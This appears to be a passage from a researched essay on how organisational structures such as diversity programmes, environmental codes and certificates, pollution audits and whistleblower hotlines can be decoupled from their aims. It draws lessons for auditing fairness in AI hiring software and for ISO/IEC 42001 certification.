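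The researchers recorded only whether a company had a committee, so some of the committees they counted may never have met. If the inactive committees achieved nothing, the active ones must have done better than the average in the table.

### Odds and shares

A 27% rise in the odds can mean a rise of less than one percentage point in a group's share of management posts. The odds are the share of managers who belong to the group divided by the share who don't. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women held 1.4% of management posts, so the odds were 0.014/0.986, or about 0.0142. Raising those odds by 27% gives about 0.0180, or a share of about 1.8%.

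White women started from 23%, or odds of 0.299. A 19% rise takes the odds to 0.355 and the share to 26.2%. In percentage points, white women gained about eight times as much as black women, even though their odds rose by less. In a workplace with 90 managers, the committee would account for roughly three more white women and about a third of one black woman. Kalev and colleagues call the effects modest and say these programmes alone "will not soon change the look of management".

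The odds also swing widely when a group starts with very few managers. The logarithm of zero odds is undefined, so the researchers replaced a share of zero with half of one manager's share. In a workplace with 50 managers, none of them a black woman, that is 1%. When the workplace promotes one black woman, the share becomes 2% and the odds double. Much of the estimated change for black managers must therefore come from single appointments. The results held up when the researchers replaced the zeros in other ways, and they added a separate variable for workplaces with nobody from the group in management. Even so, the direction of these effects is more certain than their exact size.

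### Programmes that someone oversees

The weaker programmes did better at workplaces that also had an affirmative action plan, a committee or diversity staff. The estimated change in white women's odds after diversity training was −6% without any of these and +7% with one of them. For black women, mentoring had no clear effect on its own, but the estimate rose to about +35% where someone was responsible for diversity. Black men's odds still fell after networking programmes, but by about 5% instead of 16%. The improvement was statistically clear in only four of the twelve combinations Kalev and colleagues tested for the three disadvantaged groups.

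Outside oversight made a similar difference. Employers with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules, and the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs could inspect them. At workplaces without federal contracts, the odds fell after training by 9% for white women and 11% for black women. At contractors, the odds rose by 11% for white women and 9% for black men, and barely changed for black women.

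In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) looked at rules that limit managers' discretion, such as compulsory job tests, performance ratings and grievance procedures. Employers often introduce these rules to prevent discrimination. The researchers argue that managers resent the control and find ways around it. They cite an account of the Swift meatpacking company in the 1950s, where white managers told black workers that they had failed a test nobody had scored, and promoted white workers who had never taken it.

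In data from 816 workplaces, where nobody was monitoring, all seven disadvantaged groups studied lost share of management posts after employers introduced job tests for those posts. Black women's share fell by 14% of its starting level and Hispanic women's by 17%. These losses disappeared at federal contractors. At workplaces with a full-time diversity manager, they disappeared for every group except black men and black women. Dobbin and colleagues tested 80 combinations of a practice, a group and a type of monitoring. Monitoring clearly improved the result in 27 of them and clearly worsened it in three, whereas chance alone would produce about four clear results in total.

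Dobbin and colleagues did not observe managers resisting, so resentment remains an inference from the pattern. They also found an exception in programmes that sent managers out to recruit women, for instance at women's colleges. These programmes raised white women's share of management from 22.0% to 24.3% in the average workplace, and monitoring made no consistent difference to these programmes. Dobbin and colleagues think managers come to support a goal when they have worked towards it themselves.

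The 2006 and 2015 studies draw on the same 833 interviews and the same federal reports. A flaw in the survey would affect both, so the 2015 study does not independently confirm the 2006 one.

### Did the programmes cause the changes?

Employers chose when to set up a committee, and some may have done so because they were already changing. Fixed effects control for an employer's long-standing support for diversity but not for a recent change in that support. Kalev and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given programme at some point, comparing early adopters with later ones, and found similar results. They also added markers for the period two or three years before each adoption, to pick up events such as an impending lawsuit that might have prompted both the programme and the promotions. Most of the markers showed no effect, and the estimates for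 the programmes hardly changed.

Interviewees may have misremembered dates, since they were asked about events up to three decades old. The main findings held when the researchers dropped all the data from before 1990. Employers may also have relabelled ordinary jobs as management to improve their federal reports, but leaving out workplaces with sudden jumps in management jobs did not change the main findings.

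These checks can't rule out the possibility that a new head of the company set up a committee and started promoting women in the same year. The estimate would then attribute the effect of her decisions to the committee. Only something like random assignment could rule this out, and the committees weren't randomly assigned. The contrast between programmes is more convincing than any single estimate, because general enthusiasm for diversity should have made training look effective too. The contrast could still mislead if employers that chose committees were more serious about diversity than those that chose training.

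In the same data, the first 15%, 25% or 40% of employers to adopt a programme got no better results than those that followed, which contradicts the prediction about late adopters. The pay-plan research measured whether companies used what they had adopted, whereas this study measured what happened to the workforce. Early adopters may be more willing to carry out a programme without being any better at making it work. For bundled features, I expect the date of first use to predict whether a company runs the feature better than it predicts whether applicants benefit.

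### Federal enforcement since 2025

Oversight of federal contractors, which these studies link to better results, has largely ended for race and sex. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, found that government inspections of contractors had stronger and longer-lasting effects than discrimination lawsuits. Inspections that began in the 1970s still had effects in the 1990s, but the effects were smaller and briefer for inspections that began after the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement in the 1980s.

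On 21 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order behind the affirmative action rules. The Labor Department then told its compliance office to stop investigating and enforcing under the order, according to Govconlaw Blog's *DOL Publishes Final Rule Implementing the Trump Administration's Policy* (2026). The department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed the remaining regulations, effective 26 October 2026. The department expects this to save about $996 million a year in paperwork and compliance costs, according to the Government Accountability Office's review of the rule, *Department of Labor*.

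The office still enforces protections for veterans and for workers with disabilities, but Crowell's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026) describes a companion rule that narrows contractors' duties on disability. Newhouse's *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules* (2026) reports that a watchdog also found the office has no plans to restart routine audits.

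How much workers will lose is uncertain. *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026), an advocacy brief by the National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project, calls the order's success proven. It cites two studies in which several disadvantaged groups made larger gains at contractors than elsewhere between 1973 and 2003. But Kalev and colleagues found that inspections raised the odds of being in management by about 8% for white women and for black men, while winning a federal contract alone did not bring more women or black people into management.

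The change also lets researchers test whether training and job tests worked better at contractors because of the prospect of inspection. If so, contractors' results should now drift towards those of other employers. Researchers could check this with the same annual workforce reports, as long as employers continue to file them.

### AI ethics functions that resemble training or a committee

Responsible AI courses, fairness checklists and optional dashboards for developers resemble diversity training in that they give people information and rely on them to act on it. The personnel manager's reminders to recruiters amount to a small training programme, and the diversity studies give little reason to expect the reminders to change the interview list.

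The diversity committees typically brought together people from several departments to look for remedies and monitor progress. At the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, a task force set up groups to analyse the gender gap, recommend steps and establish systems for tracking results. An AI counterpart would be a group of recruiters, engineers and lawyers who receive the selection rates every quarter and have to propose a remedy when women are selected at a lower rate than men. Many ethics boards would not qualify, because they draft principles or discuss only the products that colleagues choose to bring to them, and are not accountable for results.

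We can't tell from the diversity data whether such a group needs the power to stop a launch, because the researchers did not record what powers each committee had.

Software that ranks applicants is more like the compulsory job tests, because it limits a manager's discretion. Recruiters who resent it could interview a friend from far down the list, much as the managers at Swift ignored their tests. A fairness report on the software's rankings would not show this, so detecting it also requires comparing the rankings with the people hired. Because active debiasing is automatic, it has no close counterpart among the diversity programmes, and these studies offer little guidance about it.

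Dobbin and colleagues found that diversity managers and federal contracts improved existing practices as much as new ones. An employer that got a fairness dashboard with a software subscription years ago and never used it may therefore still benefit from making someone answerable for the figures in it.

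## Emissions records set against environmental codes and certificates

Environmental programmes allow a clearer test of decoupling than diversity programmes do, because emissions are recorded separately from the programmes. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, which compiles them in the Toxic Release Inventory. A researcher who knows which companies joined a programme can look up what their plants released, without relying on anyone's account of how seriously the companies took it.

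### The chemical industry's code

In 1989, the main trade association of American chemical companies adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and the public did not distinguish much between chemical companies. Every member had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices.

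The code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

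King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. Because the inventory includes both a chemical weapon and food colouring, King and Lenox weighted the pounds released of each chemical by how small a spill triggers an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

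Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved on this relative measure more slowly than non-members. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members cut theirs no faster after the code took effect than before it.

When King and Lenox added fixed effects, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are cautious about the finding that members improved more slowly, and more confident that the code did not speed up improvement. They also mention that members may have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully than non-members did.

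### Allowing for who joins

Companies that expect trouble cutting their pollution might join the programme to learn from others, which would make it look useless, while companies already about to cut pollution might join for the credit, which would make it look effective. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove both distortions with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the difference amounts to nearly four years of progress.

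Their method uses instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a company joins but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper because Dow has to do some of the work anyway. Once Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also belongs to a member, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can then estimate how membership affects pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana. For companies with only one plant, the instruments included whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed.

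The reasoning fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana in some other way. Dow's engineers might copy a cleaner process from one plant to the other, which would make membership look better than it is. Dow might also move dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make membership look worse and could account for part of the 15.9%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that cleaner technology did not spread between plants, and tested statistically whether their instruments were consistent with one another.

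The size of the effect also depends on the sample and the model. The earlier version covered 2,735 plants and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, with increases of 7–9% in several specifications. Neither version found that the code made the average member's plant cleaner, nor had King and Lenox.

These results show a gap between the code and its purpose, but we can't tell from emissions data which kind of decoupling caused it. Some members may have ignored the code, while others may have carried out every practice in it and polluted as before.

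The same programme seems to have reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they still estimated a reduction, but a smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

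One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from routine emissions falls on its neighbours. If so, a code works better where it requires something the company already has reason to want, and an observer has to judge a structure separately for each of its purposes. For example, an employer might use an explanation tool diligently to find faults in its ranking software but never to answer a rejected applicant.

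### After outside certification

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's equivalent, in which the industry association could pass its findings to a government regulator that could shut down a plant. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited their research with helping to improve Responsible Care. From 2005 the chemical industry's association required its members to obtain certification from independent auditors.

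Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether third-party certification helped, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

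Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, and if the code had already prevented many accidents, it may have been hard to reduce them further. Still, the results fit the prediction that companies will run a programme for an outside checker without achieving more by it. The auditors certified that a member had a management system for health, safety and the environment. They did not require its emissions to fall below any particular level, and the association added no new penalty for high emissions.

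### ISO 14001

Members could combine this audit with one for ISO 14001, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for environmental management, which companies in any industry can adopt. The standard requires an organisation to identify its effects on the environment, set its own targets, carry out a plan, check the results and make corrections. An external auditor certifies the management system, usually one site at a time.

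Researchers disagree about whether certified companies pollute less. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) tabulates 16 earlier studies that used measured outcomes instead of managers' opinions. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant difference, and one found a drop in one water pollutant but not in another. The last, on 2,690 South Korean plants, found that certification made energy efficiency worse.

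A simple count of these studies is misleading, though. Four of the six that found no difference compared averages for fewer than 140 companies or plants without controlling for other factors, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of the favourable studies reported that 75% of 264 certified American plants cut their toxic emissions, but it had no uncertified plants for comparison, and emissions were falling at many plants anyway. Among the larger American studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found bigger reductions at certified plants in a sample of 3,709, while King and colleagues (2005) found no significant relationship in a sample of 7,899.

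More recent work tends to find a benefit. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022, accounting for each company's past performance. Companies that certified more of their operations used less energy per unit of output, emitted less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and relied more on renewables, but the fossil fuels they still burned were no cleaner. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might be worthwhile for large firms.

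Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues (2020), in *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance*, pooled 53 studies of 182,926 companies and found that certification had a positive effect on environmental performance on average, and a stronger one where companies had held their certificates for longer. (EMAS is the European Union's environmental management scheme.) But well-run companies may be both cleaner and more inclined to seek certificates, and pooling can't correct this bias if many of the studies share it.

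*Environmental management certification and environmental performance* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Díaz de Junguitu González de Durana, 2020) shares two authors with that analysis and came out the same year, but its findings are much less favourable. It examined 414 independently verified environmental statements from Spanish organisations registered with EMAS. Only 48.27% of about 6,700 indicators had improved, roughly what would be expected if the figures moved up and down at random. The study had no unregistered group for comparison, so the organisations might have done worse without the scheme. However, the reasons they gave for failing to improve suggested to the researchers that many were doing the bare minimum.

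### What certified plants do every day

Plants that use their environmental management system and plants that ignore it can hold the same certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared emissions at 72 American facilities and found no significant difference between certified and uncertified plants overall. When they separated the certified plants by how well they had implemented the standard, only those that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than uncertified plants.

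Boiral (2007) distinguished four ways of integrating ISO 14001 inside organisations, which he called ritual, decoupled, mobilised and proactive. In the first two, few people took part and nobody seriously questioned existing practices. In the other two, employees and production managers applied the standard and changed how they worked.

Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, looked for the same difference in a survey of all ISO 14001 certificate holders in the United States. Facilities that had built the standard into daily operations were more likely to report environmental improvement, as were those that had added specific performance goals and measured their progress, which the standard left optional. But the facilities reported both their practices and their results, and a manager who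 is proud of the system may exaggerate both. Aravind and Christmann's result is less open to this objection because their emissions figures came from the federal inventory, although their sample was small.

Together these studies make a reasonable case that differences in daily use explain much of the disagreement about ISO 14001. If samples contain different mixes of diligent and indifferent plants, their average effects will differ too. A study that recorded only whether an employer had a fairness tool would have the same problem, and its average would be a poor guide to the tool's effect at an employer that used it every week.

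### Carbon credits

Carbon credits are a clearer case of means-ends decoupling, because the projects behind them often exist and operate as described. A credit certifies that a project has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. A company can buy the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions.

Suppose a developer builds a wind farm and sells credits for the coal power it displaces. An inspector can meter the electricity the farm produces. But if the developer would have built the farm without the credits, selling them has not reduced emissions. The number of tonnes avoided can't be metered because it depends on a comparison with a world in which the credits did not exist.

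*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines studies that estimated this comparison by experiment or careful observation. It covers 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects and 51 studies of similar activities without credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. Fewer than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The figure was 68% for projects destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas from refrigerant factories, and 11% for cleaner cookstoves. Wind power projects showed no statistically significant reduction.

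A shortfall of this size is hard to attribute to sampling, although the remaining four-fifths of credits might have a better record, and applying results from uncredited cookstoves to credited ones takes some judgement. The shortfall also bears on claims about AI products. When a vendor says its debiasing tool removed a disparity of ten percentage points, the figure depends on what the model would have done without the tool, and the vendor usually chooses the earlier model for comparison.

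### A certificate for AI management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the ISO 14001 approach to AI. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, set objectives, monitor its performance and correct problems. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

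An auditor from a certification body first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. The organisation chooses and pays the certification body, so a strict auditor risks losing a client. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, changed this arrangement for pollution auditors.

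Suppose the employer in the opening case applies for a certificate, and its procedures require the personnel manager to review the fairness report every month. An auditor who asks to see her notes will find none. The audit could expose this policy-practice decoupling, or the prospect of an audit could at least prompt the employer to end it. The diligent manager would pass, even though her reminders change nothing. The auditor checks that she follows the procedure but has no duty to run test applications through the software, and the standard sets no minimum impact ratio.

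The standard sets no error rate because it has to suit both a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a company that makes spam filters, and no single rate would make sense for both. It does ask for measurable objectives where practicable, so an employer that set itself an impact ratio of 0.9 would have to record a shortfall and respond to it. But the employer writes the objective, and it could choose to train every recruiter by June instead. Yin and Schmeidler's survey suggests that the choice matters, so anyone relying on a certificate would do well to ask for the objectives behind it.

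A reader should also check whose management system the certificate covers. If the software vendor holds it, the auditor examined how the vendor builds and supplies its products. The certificate does not cover the employer's recruiters, who decide what to do with the rankings.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published outcome study of ISO/IEC 42001, such as a comparison of selection rates, error rates or complaints at certified organisations and similar uncertified ones. The ISO 14001 studies, the nearest substitute, suggest that an AI certificate could accompany real improvement where staff use the management system daily, but that the certificate alone won't show which organisations do so.

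### Unfairness has no tonnes

Anyone who tried to study ISO/IEC 42001 as King and Lenox studied Responsible Care would first have to decide what to count. Even pollution researchers face some of this difficulty, since King and Lenox had to choose toxicity weights, and theirs correlated at only 0.43 with another set the EPA was developing. But the choice of weights didn't change the pounds released, so they could redo the analysis with a third set, from Purdue University, and their findings held. A plant that releases less of every chemical has become cleaner under any of these weights.

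Measures of unfairness can move in opposite directions even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. The ranking software selects 48 qualified men and 32 qualified women for interviews. That is 80% of the qualified people in each group, which looks fair, but the impact ratio for women (their selection rate divided by the men's) is 32%/48%, or 0.67. If the vendor adjusts the software to select 40 qualified men and 40 qualified women, the impact ratio rises to 1, but the software now rejects a third of the qualified men and none of the qualified women.

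People may disagree about whether the adjustment reduced unfairness, and more data would not settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks the difference in qualifications reflects past discrimination may say it did, while a qualified man who lost his interview may say it didn't. As long as the employer interviews only qualified people, it can't equalise both figures unless it interviews nobody.

There is also no inventory of AI decisions like the one for toxic releases, so researchers depend far more on what companies choose to disclose. And selection rates depend on who applies. An employer that advertises more widely may attract many women with less experience and see its impact ratio fall, even though its software treats each applicant as before.

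These problems make it hard to rank employers by fairness or to average an effect across an industry. They are less serious when one employer chooses a measure in advance and applies it to the same applicants with a feature on and off. People may still dispute the measure, but if its result and every individual decision stay the same, the feature has not affected whom the employer selects.

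## Field experiments on auditors, hotlines and observers

Companies chose their own pay plans, diversity programmes and environmental certificates, so researchers could not fully separate the effect of a structure from the effect of being the kind of company that adopts it. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random. If a coin toss determines which plants get a stricter auditor, clean plants and plants with dishonest managers are each equally likely to land in either group. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the stricter auditor is the likely cause.

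### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, takes readings and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules are strict, allowing the regulator to strike off an auditor who files false reports and to close a plant that submits no audit.

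In practice, auditing was much looser, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one would have cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Auditors were therefore presumably reporting some readings they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator did not follow them up.

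Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants out of the 473 eligible ones around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers also assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, regardless of what they reported.

Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. These independent repeat measurements are called back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

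The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73% of audits reported a level between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% reported a level above it. In the back-checks, 19% of readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 59% were above it.

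The back-checks did not cluster below the limit as the audits did, which counts against two innocent explanations. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to pass, because cleaning is expensive, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. Either would also have made the back-checks cluster below the limit. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the audits did, which is odd if auditors were only trying to flatter their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down an unremarkable pass was cheaper than taking a sample.

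Across all pollutants, about 85% of audit readings at these plants met the standard, compared with about 56% of back-checks, so about 29% of audit readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some remained at the treated plants, where 39% of particulate audits still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

The researchers could also rule out that the treated plants simply got more honest auditors, because some audit firms, 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when the researchers had assigned it than when the plant had hired it. This is good evidence, though from one industry, that auditors report more favourably when the companies they audit pay them.

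It is less clear which part of the reform produced the result, because the researchers tested the parts together. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but it started everywhere at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately, and even with back-checks, an auditor who needs the plant's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator of AI audits who copied only the flat fee could not count on the same result.

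### Whether the plants became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged a separate survey of emissions in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average) lower at plants in the treatment group. For one measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, so a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

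Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, and many of them stayed over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator's records show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit.

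The 0.21 figure is less robust than the findings about false reports. It depends partly on extreme readings from a few untreated plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

Random assignment establishes what the reform did at these plants over two years, but not whether the effect would last or what would happen under a weaker regulator. Duflo and colleagues mention that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. In Gujarat, better information reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to cut off a plant's electricity. Making a bias audit honest may not change what an employer does if a poor result leads to no penalty or loss of customers.

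### Applying back-checks to AI audits

The Gujarat experiment did not involve AI, but its method carries over quite well to AI audits, which are easier to check in one respect. The colleges had to measure different smoke some days after the auditor's visit, whereas a second auditor of hiring software can run the same stored applications through the same version of the software. Suppose the employer's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.83 for women, and the second auditor gets 0.71 from the same files. If the software always gives the same application the same score, random variation can't explain the gap. The employer's auditor may have left out a job category, counted selections differently, or never run the test.

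This requires the employer to keep the applications and the vendor to keep the old version. An outsider without access to these can submit test applications instead. Researchers already test deployed AI systems from outside, and such a test works as a back-check when an auditor has reported on the same system. A discrepancy between the test and the audit is weaker evidence, because the test applicants may differ from the real ones.

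Researchers can look for clustering without further access if they have a large number of published results. Suppose 200 audits of hiring software include 60 impact ratios between 0.80 and 0.85 but only six between 0.75 and 0.80. The auditors may have turned failing results into passing ones, for instance by choosing a period that gave a higher ratio. Vendors may also have adjusted their software until it really passed, or employers with failing results may have kept them private.

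Back-checks would help separate these explanations. If auditors nudged the results, many of the repeated measurements would fall below 0.80. The cluster would remain if the software really passes or if employers hid their failures, so an investigator would also have to examine employers that published nothing. In Gujarat, too, roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, and the researchers saw signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

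A lack of clustering wouldn't prove that the auditors were honest, because they have reason to aim for 0.80 only if somebody reacts to a lower figure, and New York City's hiring law sets no minimum. An employer that chooses and pays its own bias auditor creates the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied, with or without a threshold.

### Testing hotlines by using them

Since 2002, US law has required listed companies to give employees an anonymous way to report accounting misconduct. Most use a hotline, which may be a telephone number, a web form or an email address. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, reports that evidence on how such systems perform is rare because they are hard to study in the field. It adds that these systems can make a company where misconduct is common look compliant.

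Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about possible misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, and about 10% did not respond in time.

An earlier version of the study, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, describes the procedure in detail. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized American ones. He wrote four messages, had compliance officers check that they were realistic, and sent them in random order over two months:

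- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for his child's school, and may later vote on the company's zoning.
- Someone is holding back invoices in a way that could distort the accounts.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, and the writer doesn't drink for religious reasons.

Strictly speaking, this was a field test rather than an experiment, because it had no control group. Random sampling makes the results a fair guide to the 685 companies, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a company changed its hotline. Because the study covered only larger companies, Soltes expected it to make hotlines look better than they are elsewhere.

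Soltes was able to test the hotlines of 231 companies, and 49 of them had at least one obstacle. Some phone lines were dead and some emails bounced. One company's anonymous address accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, an employee told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring him back and say she could take an anonymous report.

The most common fault was a link to the general website of an outside hotline provider. The provider would tell anyone who called for help to ask their own company for the right address. Two providers ran more than 90% of the web hotlines. An outsourced hotline resembles a bundled fairness feature in that a company can buy a working product and never check that its staff can reach it. Soltes thought many hotlines had probably worked at first and then deteriorated, so an obstacle is evidence of policy-practice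 decoupling but not of bad intentions.

Companies did much better once a message got through. For 64 of the 638 messages, the company either didn't reply within two weeks or closed the case without replying. Replies took 4.7 days on average, and questions about harassment and discrimination did about as well as financial ones. This counts against the view that hotlines are mostly for show. But the advice was inconsistent. The 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more information split almost evenly between yes and no.

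A prompt reply also doesn't mean anyone investigates. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody followed them up adequately. Employees called at least seven times over two years about one scheme, which eventually cost the company more than $100,000.

An outsider could not have guessed which hotlines worked. Companies that a standard model predicted to have weak accounting controls were more likely to discourage anonymous reports, as one might expect, but less likely to have obstacles to reporting. Company characteristics also explained little about how companies replied.

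The same approach suits the channels through which people question AI decisions. A tester could apply for a job, get rejected by the software, and use the advertised address to ask for an explanation or a human review. The tester would record whether the request reached a person, how long the reply took and whether the reply dealt with that application. This needs no cooperation from the employer and can take place when the employer expects no audit, but it involves some deception and takes up staff time. Soltes worded his messages as questions about what might happen so that companies would not start costly investigations. He also agreed not to name the companies.

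### How a diversity programme affects observers

If a structure brings approval whether or not it works, as Meyer and Rowan argued, people should judge a company more favourably when they learn it has one. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) tested this in six experiments. Participants read about a company and judged how it treated women or ethnic minorities. A random half learned that the company had a diversity programme or award, or thought about their own employer's diversity efforts. The others got something neutral, such as a general mission statement. All were scenario experiments on paper or online, and only the last drew on participants' real workplaces.

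| Participants | Diversity structure | Judgement | With structure | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 white adults | Diversity statement | Company's procedures are fair to minorities (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.33 |
| 66 white men | Training on women's success | Would side with women who sued (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 white male students | Diversity statement and training | Sex discrimination occurs (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
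| 55 white men | Award from *Working Mother* magazine | Women's lawsuit is valid (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 white adults | Diversity statement | Black employee's claim is valid (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 white adults with management experience | Own employer's diversity efforts | Black employee's claim is valid (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

The second experiment is closest to ranking software. The male participants saw 40 applicants, 20 men and 20 women with identical sets of qualifications, and then a shortlist of seven men and three women. The selection rates were 35% for men and 15% for women, an impact ratio of 0.43, far below the four-fifths threshold. Participants who had read that managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success" rated the company as fairer to women than did participants who read that it was called "Fostering Employee Success". They were also less willing to support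 women who sued. In the fifth experiment, participants who had read a diversity statement liked the complaining employee less.

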